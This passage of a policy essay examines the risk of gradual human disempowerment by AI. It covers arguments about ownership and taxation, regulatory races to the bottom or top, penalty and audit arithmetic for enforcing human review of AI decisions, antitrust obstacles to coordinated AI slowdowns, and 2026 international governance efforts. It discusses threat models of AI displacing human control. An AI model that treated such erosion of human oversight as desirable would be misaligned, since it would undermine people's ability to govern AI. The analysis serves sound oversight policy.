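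Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people rather than pass to AI. That group would be small enough to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its members would have truthful AI advisers if developers had solved alignment. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

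Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise against technologies they fear, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives. Arbel and colleagues similarly point out that people would keep the power to vote and regulate AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that regulation would need cooperation on an unprecedented scale. He argues that rules requiring human oversight would be expensive and hard to enforce, that countries would compete to relax them, and that some people would pretend to make decisions an AI was making. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that trade stops protecting people once AI no longer depends on them,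 and that laws would protect people after that only if those laws still bound AI.

The objection about ownership is strong, but it gives little reason to expect human-directed firms to survive. Davidson writes that he could compete by letting his AIs make as much money as possible without any oversight, so people could own every company and still approve almost none of the decisions. His point about cooperation is more relevant, though it applies better to a handful of AI developers than to an industry with 1,000 firms.

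### When governments compete, standards can fall or rise

Governments sometimes attract business by weakening their rules. In 1978, the US Supreme Court let a national bank charge customers in other states the interest rates allowed in its home state. South Dakota removed its limit on rates, Citibank moved its credit-card business there, and Delaware soon passed a similar law.

Competition can also raise standards, a pattern the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to keep selling in its large market. Other states later adopted California's limits. German carmakers, which already made cleaner cars for American buyers, supported stricter limits in Europe.

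South Dakota's rule applied to the bank wherever it lent, while California's applied to every new car sold in the state, wherever it was made. Shipping has both kinds of rule. Owners can register ships in countries with lax standards, but European ports, which have coordinated their inspections since 1982, can detain unsafe visiting ships wherever they are registered.

Like licensing laws, a rule requiring human review should therefore apply to decisions about local residents, wherever the company is registered. California's law on refusing medical care does roughly this. But such a rule may not spread as the exhaust limits did. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the similar "Brussels effect", through which European rules spread, depends on companies finding it impractical or too expensive to make separate versions for different markets. Companies can easily set their software to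 require human approval only for Californian patients.

Human review is also harder to verify than car emissions. A laboratory can measure a car's exhaust without visiting the factory, but a refusal letter looks the same whether or not a doctor read the file.

### How large a penalty has to be

If a firm gains $15 from each task it stops reviewing and auditors catch 2% of those tasks, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $750 ($15 divided by 0.02) to make skipping review unprofitable. If auditors examine 2% of tasks but recognise a sham review only half the time, the penalty must exceed $1,500.

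Auditing is cheap. For a firm with 100,000 tasks a year, a 2% audit means 2,000 checks, which cost $40,000 at $20 each. If the firm has dropped review entirely and the auditors detect this in every task they check, penalties of $750 per task total $1.5 million, exactly what the firm saved. But a firm with only $1 million could pay no more than that, so it would still be $500,000 ahead. The government could prevent this by requiring a deposit in advance.

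It could also suspend the firm. A 2% sample is unlikely to include any particular task, but it would soon detect a firm that made a policy of skipping review. If the firm skipped review on just 100 of its 100,000 tasks, the audit would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the firm earns $30 a task with review, a year's suspension costs it $3 million, twice what it could have saved by skipping review for a year.

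### Who can enforce review

Private buyers can enforce review as well as governments, but they see less.

| Means | What the enforcer can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers refuse to deal | Contract terms, and logs if the supplier shares them | Too few customers may take part |
| Certification | Records and staff during inspections, and responses to planted errors | The firm pays the inspector and can look for a lenient one |
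| Public procurement | Whatever records the contract covers | Applies only to what the government buys |
| National law | Records, emails and testimony that authorities can compel | Weak against firms abroad |
| International agreement | What governments report or let inspectors see | Governments can refuse or withdraw |

Suppose dropping review raises a firm's profit from $30 to $45 a task. The firm then loses money by dropping review only if customers who refuse to buy unreviewed work account for more than a third of its sales. One big buyer may be enough, but scattered consumers probably won't be. Refusing to deal also hurts the firms that do it, and Chassang's norm enforcers lost many trades this way. A stock exchange can impose a speed bump, or short delay, on every trader because all orders pass through it, but most markets have no central point where a rule can be applied to everyone.

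Outsiders currently see very little of how companies handle AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Almost none mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which experts ranked among the most severe risks. Public documents don't show how well a company manages a risk, since it may act without mentioning the risk or mention it and do nothing.

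Compulsory reporting could help even before a government sets standards. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain required them to report those emissions. A similar rule for AI could require companies to publish their review times and override rates. These figures are easier to fake than fuel bills, so auditors would need to check them.

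### Antitrust limits on agreements between competitors

Firms in a prisoner's dilemma could agree to keep review, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically and usually judge joint standards by their effects on competition. A promise to review every loan refusal looks like a quality standard, but it also stops the firms from competing by spending less on review. Good intentions don't make such an agreement lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

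Competitors may also get into legal trouble for checking on each other. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the US Justice Department holds that exchanging information can break the law even without an agreement on prices, and even if the firms share only aggregated data. The American Action Forum reports that US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since sought comments on a replacement. A company can ask for an official opinion, but Just Security notes that getting one often takes months.

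In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rivals expressed support. An earlier Anthropic essay, quoted in Lawfare, said the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This offer makes sense in a trust dilemma, but it depends on the kind of checking that antitrust law may discourage. Within weeks of Amodei's call, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers.

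AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reports that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

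The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies' profits. A narrower exemption would carry less of this risk. Another Lawfare article suggests protecting safety cooperation the way American law already protects sharing information about cyberattacks. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If firms themselves arranged Pinter's coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification, they would need permission of this kind.

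Firms have two safer options. Each can decide independently to keep review and watch whether its rivals do the same, since matching a competitor's behaviour isn't illegal in itself. American antitrust law also generally allows firms to lobby together for a law requiring review, which would bind even those that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

### International coordination in late 2026

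In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By early December, governments had agreed on few enforceable measures.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help firms learn which failures to look for, but they can't show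 whether a bank's staff read its loan decisions.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent inspectors could provide the verification that the Paris Call lacks, if governments give them access.

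The United States was unlikely to support strict rules. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). American developers that wanted to slow down together were therefore unlikely to get a federal law requiring it, and their request for an antitrust exemption had met with open suspicion.
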